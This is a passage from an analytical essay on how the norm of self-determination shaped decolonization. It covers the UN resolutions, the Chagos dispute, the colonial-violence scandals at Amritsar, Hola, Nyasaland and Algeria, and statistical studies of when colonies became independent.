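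In Resolution 1803, adopted in December 1962, the Assembly called permanent sovereignty over natural resources "a basic constituent of the right of self-determination". The Soviet Union and the United States had both tried to shape the text. Simpson thinks UN support for this right transformed international law and strengthened the countries that produced raw materials. In 1974 the Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, with better prices for raw materials and more control over foreign companies. Rich countries never accepted most of it, though they had conceded political equality, which required them to give up far less.

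In *The First Right* (2025), Simpson argues that self-determination never had a single meaning. He divides its history into five phases, and Rowse thinks he chose the word "evolution" because the concept has no final form. Governments have used self-determination for incompatible ends. American officials hoped it would open colonial markets, while many new governments thought it allowed them to seize colonists' assets. The Soviet Union justified invading Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a duty to protect the independence of socialist states. Small territories sought association, federation or even annexation in its name.

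Self-determination could discredit colonial rule despite meaning so many things, because the disagreements were mostly about what should follow that rule. Soviet, American and Indian diplomats could dispute what a free people was entitled to and still agree that an African people ruled by a European governor was not free. The vagueness probably helped, since the 1960 declaration would have lost many of its 89 votes if it had defined the term precisely.

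### Overseas colonies, inside colonial borders

The agreement depended on leaving many peoples out. Resolution 1541 applied to territories geographically separate from the country governing them, so in effect states had to report only on their overseas colonies. This excluded the Soviet republics in Central Asia and indigenous peoples in the Americas. Belgium had argued in the early 1950s that the United Nations should ask about such peoples too. It had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but its argument was hard to answer on principle. During the debate on Resolution 1514, Canada reminded the Assembly that its prime minister had invited Khrushchev to allow free elections in the nations under Soviet domination.

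The sixth paragraph of Resolution 1514 further limited the right by condemning any attempt to disrupt a country's "national unity and the territorial integrity". Indonesia, which claimed Dutch-held western New Guinea, had helped write the paragraph with that territory in mind. Its delegate, L. N. Palar, said the Dutch were misusing self-determination to prolong colonial rule. The Dutch delegate could not see how a right belonging to all peoples excluded only those of western New Guinea. Indonesia took over the territory in 1963, and in 1969 about a thousand representatives, selected under Indonesian control, voted unanimously to remain part of Indonesia.

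Guatemala also wanted paragraph 6 to protect its claim to Belize, then a British colony. It proposed an amendment saying that self-determination could never impair a state's right to recover territory, and withdrew it only after sponsors assured it that the paragraph already covered the point. Belize still became independent in 1981. The old colonial border prevailed in both cases, since Belize had been a separate colony and western New Guinea had been part of the Dutch East Indies. The inhabitants' wishes had little to do with the difference in outcome.

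New governments had good reasons to keep those borders, since almost all of them ruled mixed populations and redrawing one frontier would have invited claims on many others. But the rule left no remedy for people who felt trapped in the new state. When Biafra tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, its leaders cited the right of self-determination in the human rights covenants. Only a handful of governments recognized Biafra, and Nigeria defeated it in a war that killed a great many civilians. Bangladesh did break away from Pakistan in 1971, with the help of the Indian army.

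In 2007 the Assembly adopted a declaration that gives indigenous peoples a right to self-determination in almost the same words as the covenants, but rules out breaking up existing states. In practice the right means self-government and some control over land. Simpson counts indigenous peoples' campaigns among the main developments of the late twentieth century, and Rowse adds that land rights are also a claim to natural resources.

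### The norm today

Few governments now defend colonial rule in principle. Voters in New Caledonia, which is still on the United Nations' list of territories, rejected independence from France three times between 2018 and 2021, although supporters of independence boycotted the last vote. Western Sahara is the most populous territory still on the list. Morocco, itself once under French and Spanish rule, has controlled most of it since Spain left in the 1970s. The norm seems to be weaker against a neighboring state than against a distant European one, and western New Guinea is another example of this.

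The best recent test of the norm's strength is the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain governed the islands together with Mauritius until it separated them in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) reports that Britain then evicted as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. Mauritius argued that Britain had broken up a colony before freeing it, which paragraph 6 of Resolution 1514 forbade.

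In February 2019 the International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to one, that the decolonization of Mauritius had not been lawfully completed and that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. The judges found that Resolution 1514, though formally a recommendation, expressed a right that already existed in customary law. Three months later the General Assembly voted 116 to 6 to demand that Britain withdraw within six months. Britain replied that the court's opinion was not binding and continued to administer the islands.

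Britain opened negotiations in 2022, and in May 2025 it signed a treaty giving Mauritius sovereignty over the whole Chagos Archipelago. Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, at a cost of at least £120 million a year. Keir Starmer's government defended the treaty as protecting the base from future court rulings, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026). On that account, Britain gave way because the self-determination norm had made its title legally risky, largely regardless of whether ministers thought the title unjust.

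The treaty then lost American support and stalled. President Trump had welcomed it in 2025, but in January 2026 he called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" during a quarrel with Britain and other allies over Greenland. The legislation ran out of time in Parliament that May. In September the British defense secretary, Wes Streeting, said the deal could not go ahead without American support. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that by offering the lease, Mauritius had tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers.

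The Chagossians have had little say. International law treats the islands as part of Mauritius because Britain once governed them from there, some 2,000 kilometers away, so the wishes that matter are those of the people of Mauritius. Some Chagossians support the transfer, while others want to decide the islands' future themselves.

In early November 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement". He and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reported that the Chagos treaty was still unratified. Mauritius insisted that any talks about the base "must proceed on the basis of our sovereignty", according to Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*.

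## How doubt about empire reached the rulers

A government can give up territory without believing that its rule there is unjust, as Britain's defense of the Chagos treaty suggests. Other rulers left colonies because they no longer believed they had a right to govern, or because the people they relied on would no longer obey. These withdrawals could look much the same to someone living in the colony, but a ruler who would yield to one kind of pressure might not yield to another.

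### Conviction, need and constraint

Legitimacy can influence a ruler through conviction, need or constraint. Suppose a colonial governor facing a general strike considers ordering his troops to fire on the strikers. If he holds back because he believes he has no right to kill them, he acts from conviction. If he has no such belief but expects his soldiers to refuse an order they think wrong, he acts from need, because he depends on people who care whether his rule is rightful. If the soldiers would obey but a court could convict him afterward or a parliament could dismiss him, he acts under constraint.

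The governor's own conviction would restrain him even if his soldiers obeyed every order and no court could stop him. His need for soldiers restrains him only until he finds others, and a court or parliament constrains him only as long as it is willing to act. Both need and constraint depend on somebody's conviction, though not necessarily his. One person can also matter in both ways. A Frenchman of twenty-one in 1960 could constrain the government by voting against it, and he might also be a conscript whom the army needed.

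Rulers' accounts of their motives are unreliable. Politicians like to describe a forced retreat as a matter of principle, and when they do act on principle, they may tell skeptical colleagues that they are only being realistic. Most of them probably had several reasons at once.

### Crawford's theory of ethical argument

The political scientist Neta Crawford tries to explain how rulers and their publics come to hold new convictions. *Argument and Change in World Politics* (Crawford, 2002) traces the end of colonialism to a long history of ethical argument. Her chapter *Ethical argument and argument analysis* (2002) defines an ethical argument as a claim that a course of action is right and that others ought to follow it, made by someone willing to persuade them but not to force them.

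The process begins with a practice that seems so normal that nobody has to defend it. Crawford thinks colonialism seemed this way until the early twentieth century. Critics first have to show that the practice is a choice and needs a justification. Drieschová (2005), reviewing Crawford's book in *Neta C. Crawford*, illustrates this with slavery. Europeans had long believed, following Aristotle, that some people were born to rule and others to serve. When part of the white elite came to see slaves as fellow human beings, this belief no longer fitted what they saw. Critics could use this contradiction, but their audience would have dismissed them at once if they had not also appealed to things it already accepted.

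Once people have to defend a practice, they can lose the argument over whether it is right. Much of that argument is about how to describe the practice, which Crawford calls framing. She thinks whoever wins the dispute over framing largely decides which later arguments will sound persuasive. A prison officer who beats a detainee to make him work may call it rehabilitation, while a critic calls it torture. Critics can also appeal to the audience's view of itself, in what Crawford calls an identity argument: civilized nations do not do this, we are civilized, so we must stop.

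If enough people are persuaded, the critics gain political power and can change institutions. In 1807 Britain banned its own slave trade, and it later used its navy against other countries' slave ships. The ban became the starting point for further argument, so reformers no longer had to prove that the trade was wrong. Crawford sees the League's mandates and the United Nations trusteeship system as similar steps, because they made criticism of colonial rule routine, and gentler practices gradually spread from the mandates to other colonies.

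The campaigners against the slave trade did not mean to end the empire, and European governments later cited the suppression of slavery as a reason for conquering Africa, where they then used forced labor. According to Drieschová, Crawford still counts the abolition of the slave trade as the start of the empire's fall, because it established that Europeans could not treat other people however they liked.

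Drieschová mainly objects that the theory is hard to refute, because Crawford can always reply that a failed ethical argument needs more time. Drieschová also doubts Crawford's use of the fall in French support during the wars in Indochina and Algeria, since people may have become less willing to die for the state, whatever they thought of colonial rule. These criticisms are fair, though Crawford argues at length against economic and military explanations. Crawford's sequence is more useful for describing how opinion changes than for predicting when it will.

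### Strang's contradiction

Crawford expects arguments to have more effect in democracies, where parliaments, elections and newspapers give people regular occasions to make them. The sociologist David Strang (1992) goes further in *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation*, arguing that a state founded on popular sovereignty, the doctrine that political authority comes from the people, cannot deny that authority to its colonies without contradicting itself.

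Under a hereditary king, the inhabitants of Madrid and Mexico are all subjects, and none has a claim to choose the government. A sharp line between the ruling country and its dependencies appears only when a community becomes the source of authority, because someone then has to decide who belongs to it. Popular sovereignty thus makes the people of the colony outsiders, but it also lets them argue that they are a people too. Strang adds that states based on popular sovereignty tend to set up colonial legislatures, where the colonized can make this argument. In his comparison of Western empires, the British, French and American ones broke up through the tension between popular sovereignty in theory and colonial rule in practice, while the Spanish and Portuguese ones, built on dynastic principles, broke up under outside pressure. These differences faded as popular sovereignty became the accepted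 model everywhere.

Yet governments lived with this contradiction for a long time. France proclaimed the sovereignty of the nation in 1789 and began conquering Algeria in 1830. Britain extended the vote at home in the same decades in which it took much of Africa. Tutelage made this possible because it let democrats say that colonized peoples would have the same right later. Strang's contradiction could embarrass a government only after that answer had stopped being convincing, so it explains why these empires were vulnerable better than it explains when they ended. Governments could also have resolved the contradiction without granting independence, through the equal citizenship that Senghor wanted and France thought too expensive.

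Scandals over colonial violence are a good test of both theories, because they made governments defend particular acts in front of their own public.

### Amritsar, 1919

On April 13, 1919, Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer ordered troops to fire without warning on an unarmed crowd in the Jallianwala Bagh, a walled open space in Amritsar. They killed 379 people and wounded over a thousand, according to the editor's note to *Churchill on Jallianwala Bagh Massacre 1919*, a transcript of Winston Churchill's speech on the case. The poet Rabindranath Tagore gave up his knighthood within weeks. Censorship kept the details from most people in Britain until December, when newspapers reported Dyer's testimony to an official committee of inquiry under Lord Hunter, a Scottish judge. Dyer said he had wanted to produce a moral effect throughout the Punjab and would have used machine guns if he could have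 got his armored cars inside. The committee's British majority condemned him for firing without warning and for too long. Its three Indian members wrote a separate, harsher report.

In June 1920 Churchill, then secretary of state for war, told the Commons that the commander-in-chief in India had recommended Dyer's retirement (Hansard, 1920). The Army Council and the Cabinet agreed. In the Commons on July 8, Montagu, the minister for India, accused Dyer of "frightfulness". The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1920), which disliked the speech, explained that Montagu was comparing Dyer with the Prussians who had killed hostages in Belgium. *British Justice*, a news agency report of the debate, describes Edward Carson's passionate plea that a man should not suffer for doing his best in a situation he had not created. The government won in the Commons, but the House of Lords voted by 129 to 86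 that the government had treated Dyer unjustly. Readers of the *Morning Post* gave him £26,000.

Churchill called the shooting "a monstrous event" and said it stood "in singular and sinister isolation". This was an identity argument of Crawford's kind. It condemned Dyer but also protected the empire, because if the massacre was foreign to British practice, Britain could punish the officer and keep India. Montagu and Churchill were probably sincere, but their conviction was about how to govern India, not whether to govern it. Need mattered too, because Montagu was about to introduce constitutional reforms that depended on Indian moderates. The constraint was mild, since Dyer lost his career but nobody prosecuted him.

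The scandal over the Amritsar massacre changed more minds in India. At the end of 1919 Mohandas Gandhi was still urging Indians to work with the reforms. By August 1920, after the Hunter report and the debates in London, he was leading a campaign of noncooperation with the government, and the massacre was one of its main grievances.

### Hola, 1959

The Mau Mau revolt broke out in Kenya in 1952, mainly among Kikuyu people who had lost land to white settlers. The colonial government declared an emergency and detained tens of thousands of people without trial. On March 3, 1959, warders at Hola camp, under British officers, beat detainees who refused to work, and eleven died. The Kenyan government first suggested that the men had died after drinking from a water cart. In a debate that June, recorded in Hansard's *Hola Detention Camp*, a speaker replied that medical evidence had shown "beyond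 any doubt" that violence was the cause.

By the time Members of Parliament debated Hola again on the night of July 27, the government had published the inquest and the disciplinary inquiry. Hansard (1959) shows that members had learned from these papers that the commissioner of prisons had warned a minister in Nairobi two weeks beforehand that the plan to force the men to work carried "the risk of someone getting hurt or killed". A district officer had also told the inquest of "a general attitude amongst all Europeans not to say anything". The commissioner was retiring a little early and the camp commandant had to leave the service, with his gratuity, but nobody else faced any consequences.

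Enoch Powell, a Conservative and former junior minister, attacked his own party's handling of the case. He argued that the ministers in Nairobi who had approved the plan were responsible, as well as the men who carried it out. One Conservative had called the dead men sub-human. Powell answered that it was "a fearful doctrine" to decide that a person's death mattered less because of what he had been. He said Britain could not have one standard in Africa and another at home, because "all influence of man upon man, rests upon opinion".

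In his speech on Hola, Powell asked Britain to follow its own rules in governing Kenya, not to leave, although historians have treated Hola as the moral end of the British Empire in Africa. He found the colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, "without any jot or tittle of blame". Lennox-Boyd praised the speech but rejected its conclusion. The Spectator's *Westminster Commentary* (1959) could name only three Conservatives who had congratulated Powell or gone to sit beside him.

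Voters did not punish the government either, and the Conservatives increased their majority in the general election that October. Toye (2014), in *Rhetoric and Imperial Decline*, reports that 32 percent of Labour candidates and 20 percent of Liberals mentioned Hola in their election addresses, but no Conservatives did. Toye also asks why Hola became a scandal when the killings by British soldiers at Batang Kali in Malaya in 1948 had not. Part of the answer is probably that the published papers came from the government's own inquiries, so ministers could not dismiss them as propaganda.

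The detainees' deaths at Hola did affect Iain Macleod, who replaced Lennox-Boyd after the election. In *Blundell's Kenya* (1964), he wrote that Hola "helped to convince me that swift change was needed in Kenya". Early in 1960 he held a conference that put the colony on the way to African majority rule, and Kenya became independent in 1963. But he gave another reason in *Trouble in Africa* (1964), an editorial he signed in The Spectator. He argued that any slower policy would have led to "terrible bloodshed", and called this danger the heart of the argument. He wrote that Britain could not hold its African territories by force when it had failed to hold the small island of Cyprus and Charles de Gaulle could not contain Algeria.

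Macleod's wish to avoid bloodshed was partly moral, but his examples are about what force could achieve, which suggests that he was responding mainly to necessity. He was defending himself against a former colleague, Lord Salisbury, who accused him of scuttling, so he had reason to present his policy as unavoidable. Conviction seems to have made him quicker to accept a conclusion that the toll of repression already supported.

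### The Devlin report

On the day of the deaths at Hola, the governor of Nyasaland, now Malawi, declared a state of emergency. Britain had put the territory into a federation with Northern and Southern Rhodesia in 1953. White settlers dominated the federation, and Hastings Banda's Nyasaland African Congress was resisting it. Ministers in London said that the Congress had been planning a massacre. According to civilresistance.info's *Malawi (Nyasaland)*, 1,300 Africans were detained and 51 were killed.

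A commission appointed by the British government and led by Patrick Devlin, a High Court judge, heard 455 witnesses individually and about 1,300 more in groups. The commissioners agreed that the governor had to act. But they rejected the evidence of a murder plot, found that the authorities had used illegal force and burned the houses of suspected Congress sympathizers, and called Nyasaland a police state. TIME's *The Devlin Report* saw it as a sign of a strong legal system that a commission could accuse the government that appointed it.

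The government was not obliged to accept the verdict. In the debate of July 28, as Hansard (1959) records, the attorney general asked the Commons to endorse the finding that the emergency was justified, but he disputed much of the rest. James Callaghan, for Labour, complained that the government was picking out the facts it liked. The government won by 316 votes to 254. Macleod and Powell both voted with it, Powell less than a day after his speech on Hola. That evening ministers refused to release Banda.

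The government changed its policy anyway. Macleod freed Banda in April 1960, the federation broke up in 1963 and Malawi became independent in 1964. Archives Hub's *Devlin Commission of Enquiry, Nyasaland* credits the Devlin report with helping to convince the government that the African majority would not accept the federation. If so, the report failed to constrain the government in Parliament and mattered more because ministers learned from it how little cooperation they could expect. Callaghan read out a cable from the manager of a large company in Nyasaland, who wanted the government to accept the report because future development depended on African confidence.

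### Torture in Algeria

France fought the National Liberation Front (FLN) in Algeria from November 1954, and both sides killed civilians. Thomas (2014), in *Rhetoric of Massacre and Reprisal in Algeria's War of Independence*, argues that mass killing leaves no room for compromise. *Repression, reprisals and rhetorics of massacre in Algeria's war* describes how French officials, officers and settlers used earlier Algerian atrocities to justify ever wider repression. In January 1957 the government gave paratroopers police powers in Algiers, where the FLN was planting bombs in cafés. The paratroopers systematically tortured suspects with electric shocks and water.

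People in France learned of the torture from returning conscripts, priests, lawyers and a few newspapers. Henri Alleg, a Communist editor whom the paratroopers had tortured, smuggled out an account that appeared in February 1958 as *The Question*. It sold tens of thousands of copies before the government seized it. The historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet investigated the case of Maurice Audin, a young mathematician who had vanished after paratroopers arrested him, and showed that the army's claim that he had escaped was false. Many protesters compared the army with the Gestapo, which turned Césaire's argument about Nazism and colonial rule against a government with many former members of the Resistance.

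Some officials gave up their posts out of conviction. Paul Teitgen, a senior police official in Algiers whom the Germans had tortured during the war, recognized the same marks on prisoners and resigned. General Jacques de Bollardière asked to leave his command and received sixty days of fortress arrest for publicly supporting the protest. Neither man stopped the torture, because the army could replace them. In September 1960, 121 writers, artists and academics, including Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, declared that they respected the refusal to take up arms against the Algerians. The government suspended those who worked for the state, and no mass refusal followed.

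The government faced few constraints in Algeria because Parliament had voted it special powers in 1956, with Communist support. Guy Mollet's government set up a commission in 1957 to protect individual rights, but it had little effect, and later amnesties protected torturers from trial. The settlers and much of the army feared that Paris would negotiate, and their revolt in May 1958 brought de Gaulle back to power.

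De Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959, and three-quarters of those who voted in a January 1961 referendum approved. At a press conference that April he said that decolonization was France's policy because it was in France's interest, and that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. France then had some 400,000 soldiers in Algeria. When four generals seized Algiers later that month to stop him, many conscripts refused to follow them, and the revolt collapsed within days. De Gaulle needed those conscripts, but their refusal showed loyalty to the elected government and a wish to go home more clearly than any view about the rights of Algerians. The protest against torture probably made the war harder to defend and so added to the public's weariness with it, but it did not determine de Gaulle's decision.

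### Camps and hidden files

Telling the history of empire through speeches like Powell's can flatter the rulers. It also supports the idea that Britain was unusually open to shame, which George Orwell and Hannah Arendt used to explain Gandhi's success. Powell's party had been in office while the Kenyan government ran the camps and hanged more than a thousand people. The detainees at Hola had forced the issue themselves by refusing to work. Another detainee, Kariuki son of Muriathi, asked the inquest for protection before he testified, and the government would not promise to move him to another camp.

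*Facts about Atrocity* (Linstrum 2017) finds that a great many people in Britain knew something about colonial violence, contrary to the claim that the public did not know. Conscripts told their families about beatings and showed them photographs. The Communist *Daily Worker* printed a picture of a British serviceman in Malaya holding up a severed head. But this knowledge reached people as private talk, as fiction, or as reports from the far left that others distrusted. Respectable newspapers wanted facts beyond dispute, which in practice often meant facts from officials. In December 1952, more than six years before the scandal over Hola, Oliver Woods, the colonial correspondent of *The Times*, told colleagues in London that he was distressed by the "beating up" of prisoners in Kenya. He also passed on allegations of sadistic torture. Linstrum uses him to show how much more reporters could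 know than they told their readers.

Governments also hid what they could. In 2011 Britain admitted that it had kept thousands of colonial files, including some on torture in Kenya, in a secure facility at Hanslope Park. Officials had burned many others as the colonies became independent. Even Macleod, whom Hola had helped to convince, directed in 1961 that new governments should not receive papers that might embarrass Britain.

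Knowledge of violence and outrage at it were therefore not enough to change policy. Amritsar and Hola led to similarly light punishments and anxious speeches, but India waited another twenty-eight years for independence and Kenya less than five. By 1959 Ghana was already independent, and Macleod later wrote that Britain's decision to grant it independence had been the real turning point for the rest of Africa. A minister troubled by Hola had an accepted alternative to colonial rule, which Montagu had lacked in 1920.

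The concealment is still evidence that legitimacy mattered. Officials who expected no consequences would have had little reason to burn files or invent a story about a water cart. They feared Parliament, foreign governments and the people who were about to take over the colonies. That fear is consistent with need and constraint, and officials could have felt it without doubting their right to rule.

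## How much of decolonization did the norm cause?

Officials who burned files before leaving a colony cared how their rule would look, but they might have had to leave anyway. Britain was deep in debt after 1945, colonial wars were expensive, and the United States and the Soviet Union both spoke against European empires. If pressures like these were enough to end colonial rule, self-determination, as a norm among governments, mostly gave the colonial powers a respectable way to describe a retreat they could not avoid.

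### Explanations that leave the norm out

The most familiar of these explanations is that the colonial powers had become too weak. In 1945 Britain owed India more than £1 billion, and France and the Netherlands were recovering from German occupation. If weakness was decisive, the colonies should have become independent soon after the war, starting with those of the weakest empires. South Asia and Indonesia fit this well, but Africa doesn't, because Britain and France were far richer in 1960 than in 1945, and Portugal, one of the poorest colonial powers, kept its colonies longest. Reus-Smit adds that in most cases weakness made governments more committed to their empires.

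A government that could afford its colonies might still have left because of the burden of repression. If so, the colonies that fought should have become independent first. Vietnam and Algeria did win independence through long wars, but most of the eighteen colonies that became independent in 1960 had not fought one. The burden of repression could still explain their independence if a war in one colony made a government less willing to risk another elsewhere.

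Superpower pressure should have worked best on governments that needed American money. That pressure worked in 1949, when the United States threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands over Indonesia. But American opposition to empire faded as the Cold War intensified, and in 1960 the United States abstained on Resolution 1514 along with the colonial powers. Portugal, a NATO ally, kept its African colonies for another fourteen years. Tesser also stresses the role of the great powers and of self-interested local elites.

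Finally, colonies may have stopped being worth having. Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner argued in 2011 that economic development reduces the gains from seizing land, minerals and capital, while rising labor costs make conquest more expensive. On their theory, the most developed countries should lose interest in empire first, which fits Portugal's late withdrawal. The order in which Britain gave up its colonies seems to fit less well. Malaya and Ghana, whose rubber, tin and cocoa earned scarce dollars, became independent in 1957, eight years before the Gambia, which exported little except peanuts. But British companies kept their plantations and mines in Malaya after 1957, so perhaps Britain no longer had to govern a place to profit from it.

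These explanations overlap with the norm. Repression becomes harder when local policemen stop obeying, so it was difficult partly because colonial rule had lost legitimacy. Crediting the norm with some percentage of decolonization therefore makes little sense. A better test is whether the other explanations can account for when colonies became independent, which ones did, and what replaced colonial rule.

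### Evidence on timing

Sociologists have studied the timing of decolonization with event history analysis, which is similar to the methods medical researchers use to study mortality. For each territory in each year, the sociologists record whether it became independent, then estimate which factors raised or lowered the chance of independence.

Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, applied this method to the Western overseas empires. He found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with the age of the colony. This counts against the doctrine of tutelage, since longer guardianship did not bring independence closer. Barbados had been an English, later British, colony since the 1620s and Uganda a British protectorate only since the 1890s, yet they became independent within about four years of each other.

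Strang concluded that the causes of decolonization lay mainly outside the individual colony. He thought a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial discourse, and diffusion, meaning that independence in one colony made it more likely in others, helped explain the timing. His results rule out the idea that each colony gradually matured toward independence, but they are less helpful for choosing among outside causes, because a world war, a change in American policy and a new norm would all affect old and young colonies at the same time.

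In *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, Wimmer and Feinstein tested a wider range of theories on 145 of today's states. They followed each territory from 1816 until it became a nation-state, which they defined as an independent state that has a constitution and claims to rule in the name of a nation of equal citizens. Their data therefore include the Ottoman, Habsburg and Soviet empires, as well as kingdoms that had never been colonies. By 2001, 139 of the 145 had become nation-states.

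They found that what happened nearby mattered a great deal. Their coefficients imply the following changes in a territory's odds of becoming a nation-state in a given year:

- Each nation-state founded in the neighborhood during the previous five years raised the odds by about two-thirds.
- Each one founded in the same empire during those years raised them by about 13 percent, so ten of them would more than triple the odds.
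- Each war in the territory during the previous year raised them by about 60 percent.
- Each war elsewhere in the empire raised them by about a third.

After 1914, war in the territory itself no longer had a statistically significant effect, but war elsewhere in the empire still did. This supports the version of the repression argument in which one colony's war helps free another. Wimmer and Feinstein suggest that the fighting in Algeria and Cameroon made France less willing to obstruct West African independence, and that the revolts in Kenya and Malaya helped speed up Ghana's independence.

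They found no sign that a worldwide norm had an effect. A territory was no more likely to become a nation-state when many nation-states already existed, or when its ruler belonged to many international organizations. When they retested Strang's evidence for worldwide diffusion, it disappeared once they left out the years after 1955, so it depends on the decolonization of Africa. Democratic metropoles also did not lose their colonies sooner, contrary to Strang's argument about citizenship in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*.

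This is weaker evidence against the norm than it first appears, because a norm that spread everywhere at once would raise every colony's chances of independence in the same year, and a statistical model can hardly distinguish that from the passage of time. Wimmer and Feinstein's estimates show a steady underlying chance of nation-statehood until the Second World War and a sharp rise afterward. They decline to attribute the rise to the United Nations, since American power, the growth of the world economy or the declining popularity of empire in Britain and France might also explain it. That is a good reason not to treat the rise as evidence of a norm, but it doesn't show that there was no norm. Wimmer and Feinstein's results mainly show that a worldwide norm cannot explain why one colony became independent before another.

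They also take the spread of nationalism for granted in their model. A territory with a national organization had about three times the odds of becoming a nation-state, and they assume that such organizations gain strength partly by discrediting the existing regime. In *Waves of War*, Wimmer (2013) holds that the ideal of self-rule gradually spread over the world and "delegitimized empire after empire". So he accepts that the idea mattered, though he doubts that pressure from a worldwide norm decided individual cases.

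Far more nation-states appeared from 1956 to 1965 than Wimmer and Feinstein's model could explain, even after they allowed for wars, neighbors and the strength of the ruling state. Britain and France were still powerful enough to resist in much of Africa, but they arranged their own departure. Wimmer and Feinstein ask whether the reason was a "lack of willingness" to hold on, which their theory of power does not predict. They also suspect that yearly data are too coarse to show how quickly one independence led to the next. The norm is an obvious possible explanation for British and French unwillingness, but so is a calculation that keeping African colonies was not worth another war like the one in Algeria.

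### Did Resolution 1514 triple the rate?

As a more direct measure of the norm's effect, Reus-Smit reports that the rate of decolonization tripled in the decade after Resolution 1514, from 1.26 new states a year between 1946 and 1960 to 3.86 a year afterward. If the increase did follow the resolution, it would be good evidence that the resolution, or the change of opinion it expressed, sped up the end of empire.

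The first number can't be right as he describes it. A rate of 1.26 states a year over fifteen years comes to about nineteen states, but eighteen colonies became independent in 1960 alone. That would leave one for the previous fourteen years, when India, Pakistan, Indonesia and Ghana all became independent.

The dates of independence are easy to recount once there is a rule for what to include. Suppose the count covers every colony, protectorate, mandate and trust territory that an outside power gave up, in the year of the formal handover. Vietnam counts once, although it was divided. Singapore does not count, because it separated from an independent Malaysia. This gives nineteen new states from 1946 to 1959:

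- 1946: Syria, Jordan, the Philippines
- 1947: India, Pakistan
- 1948: Burma, Ceylon, Israel
- 1949: Indonesia
- 1951: Libya
- 1953: Laos, Cambodia
- 1954: Vietnam
- 1956: Sudan, Morocco, Tunisia
- 1957: Ghana, Malaya
- 1958: Guinea

Nineteen divided by fifteen is 1.27, almost exactly Reus-Smit's figure. The eighteen states that became independent in 1960 seem to have been left out of the earlier period and may have been counted in the later one. All eighteen were independent before the General Assembly voted on December 14. The last was Mauritania, on November 28.

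Another twenty-eight colonies became independent from 1961 to 1970. The size of the increase depends heavily on where the first period ends:

| First period | Second period | New states a year | Yearly chance for each remaining colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1956 | 1957–1970 | 1.5, then 3.5 | 1.6%, then 6.4% |
| 1946–1959 | 1960–1970 | 1.4, then 4.2 | 1.6%, then 8.7% |
| 1946–1960 | 1961–1970 | 2.5, then 2.8 | 2.9%, then 6.3% |

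The number of new states a year triples only if the second period begins in January 1960, eleven months before the resolution. To test whether the resolution caused the increase, the second period should begin at the end of 1960, and the rate then rises by about an eighth. Different counting rules, such as leaving out Syria or counting Vietnam twice, would change the figures slightly but not this result.

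The last column of the table gives Reus-Smit more support. Each handover left fewer colonies, so a steady number of new states meant a rising chance of independence for those that remained. Of the territories under foreign rule in 1946, about 97 eventually became states, and 60 of these were still not independent at the start of 1961. Their yearly chance of independence over the next decade was more than double the average for 1946–1960, and about four times the average for 1946–1959. Decolonization did speed up and stay fast, but the change had begun before the vote.

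Even the date of 1960 is limited evidence, because a colony's independence often came years after the decision to grant it. *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (Lee and Paine 2017) describes a transitional phase in many colonies, when local leaders ran internal affairs and independence was clearly planned. Ghana was in this phase from 1954 to 1957. Sierra Leone became independent four months after Resolution 1514, but a London conference had set the date in spring 1960. Any effect of the resolution on decisions would therefore appear in independence dates only after a delay.

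The count also treats every new state as a separate event. Fourteen of the eighteen colonies of 1960 had been under French rule, and they became independent through what was largely one change of policy in Paris. Eleven of them came from two federations, French West Africa and French Equatorial Africa. If each federation had become independent as a single state, as Senghor wanted for West Africa, the eleven would have counted as two. Lee and Paine note that some small colonies also became independent because their larger neighbors did.

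These dates do not rule out that the norm had an effect before 1960. A norm that gained strength through the 1950s could have contributed to the surge of 1960, but so could the war in Algeria or the example of Ghana. Neither the dates nor Reus-Smit's figure helps to choose among these explanations.

### Why democracies fought fewer colonial wars

Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting Go Without a Fight*, studied conflicts between imperial states and their colonies from 1900 to 1994. They found that democratic imperial states were significantly less likely to go to war with colonies that were moving toward independence. Whether the colony itself was democratic made no significant difference.

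They then looked at different parts of democracy separately, and most of the effect appeared to come from institutional limits on the executive, with mass politics and political competition mattering less. This fits the aftermath of Hola, when British voters returned the government with a larger majority. It also suggests that these limits did more than public outrage to prevent colonial wars. A prime minister who has to get money and laws through a parliament may avoid a war that most voters would have tolerated.

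Goldsmith and He also found that wars were more likely when ruler and colony were closer in power, but less likely when the empire was in decline. The metropole's weakness may therefore help explain why some rulers left peacefully, even though it is a poor predictor of which empires ended first.

In *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003) divided the history of colonial war into colonial, imperialist and postcolonial periods. They found that democracies had fought many colonial wars, although the link between democracy and such wars disappeared once they controlled for other factors. After the Second World War, democracies fought fewer of these wars than non-democracies did. Ravlo and his colleagues speculate that this had to do with a change in how people saw non-Europeans.

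The two studies are consistent with each other and with the norm having had some effect. The British Parliament could already restrain ministers in 1900, when Britain was fighting to annex the Boer republics. If such restraint prevented colonial wars mainly after 1945, what parliaments would accept must have changed. They may have come to see colonial rule differently, or they may only have become less willing to pay for another war. Some democracies still fought long colonial wars, as France did in Indochina and Algeria.

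### Decolonization without the norm

The political scientist Robert Jackson argued in *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization* that ideas helped cause decolonization, because governments changed their minds about what entitled a territory to be a state. A new state had once needed to show that it could govern and defend itself, but by the 1960s it was enough to have been a colony. Many of the new African states had small armies and few trained officials, so it is hard to believe that they could all have forced their rulers out.

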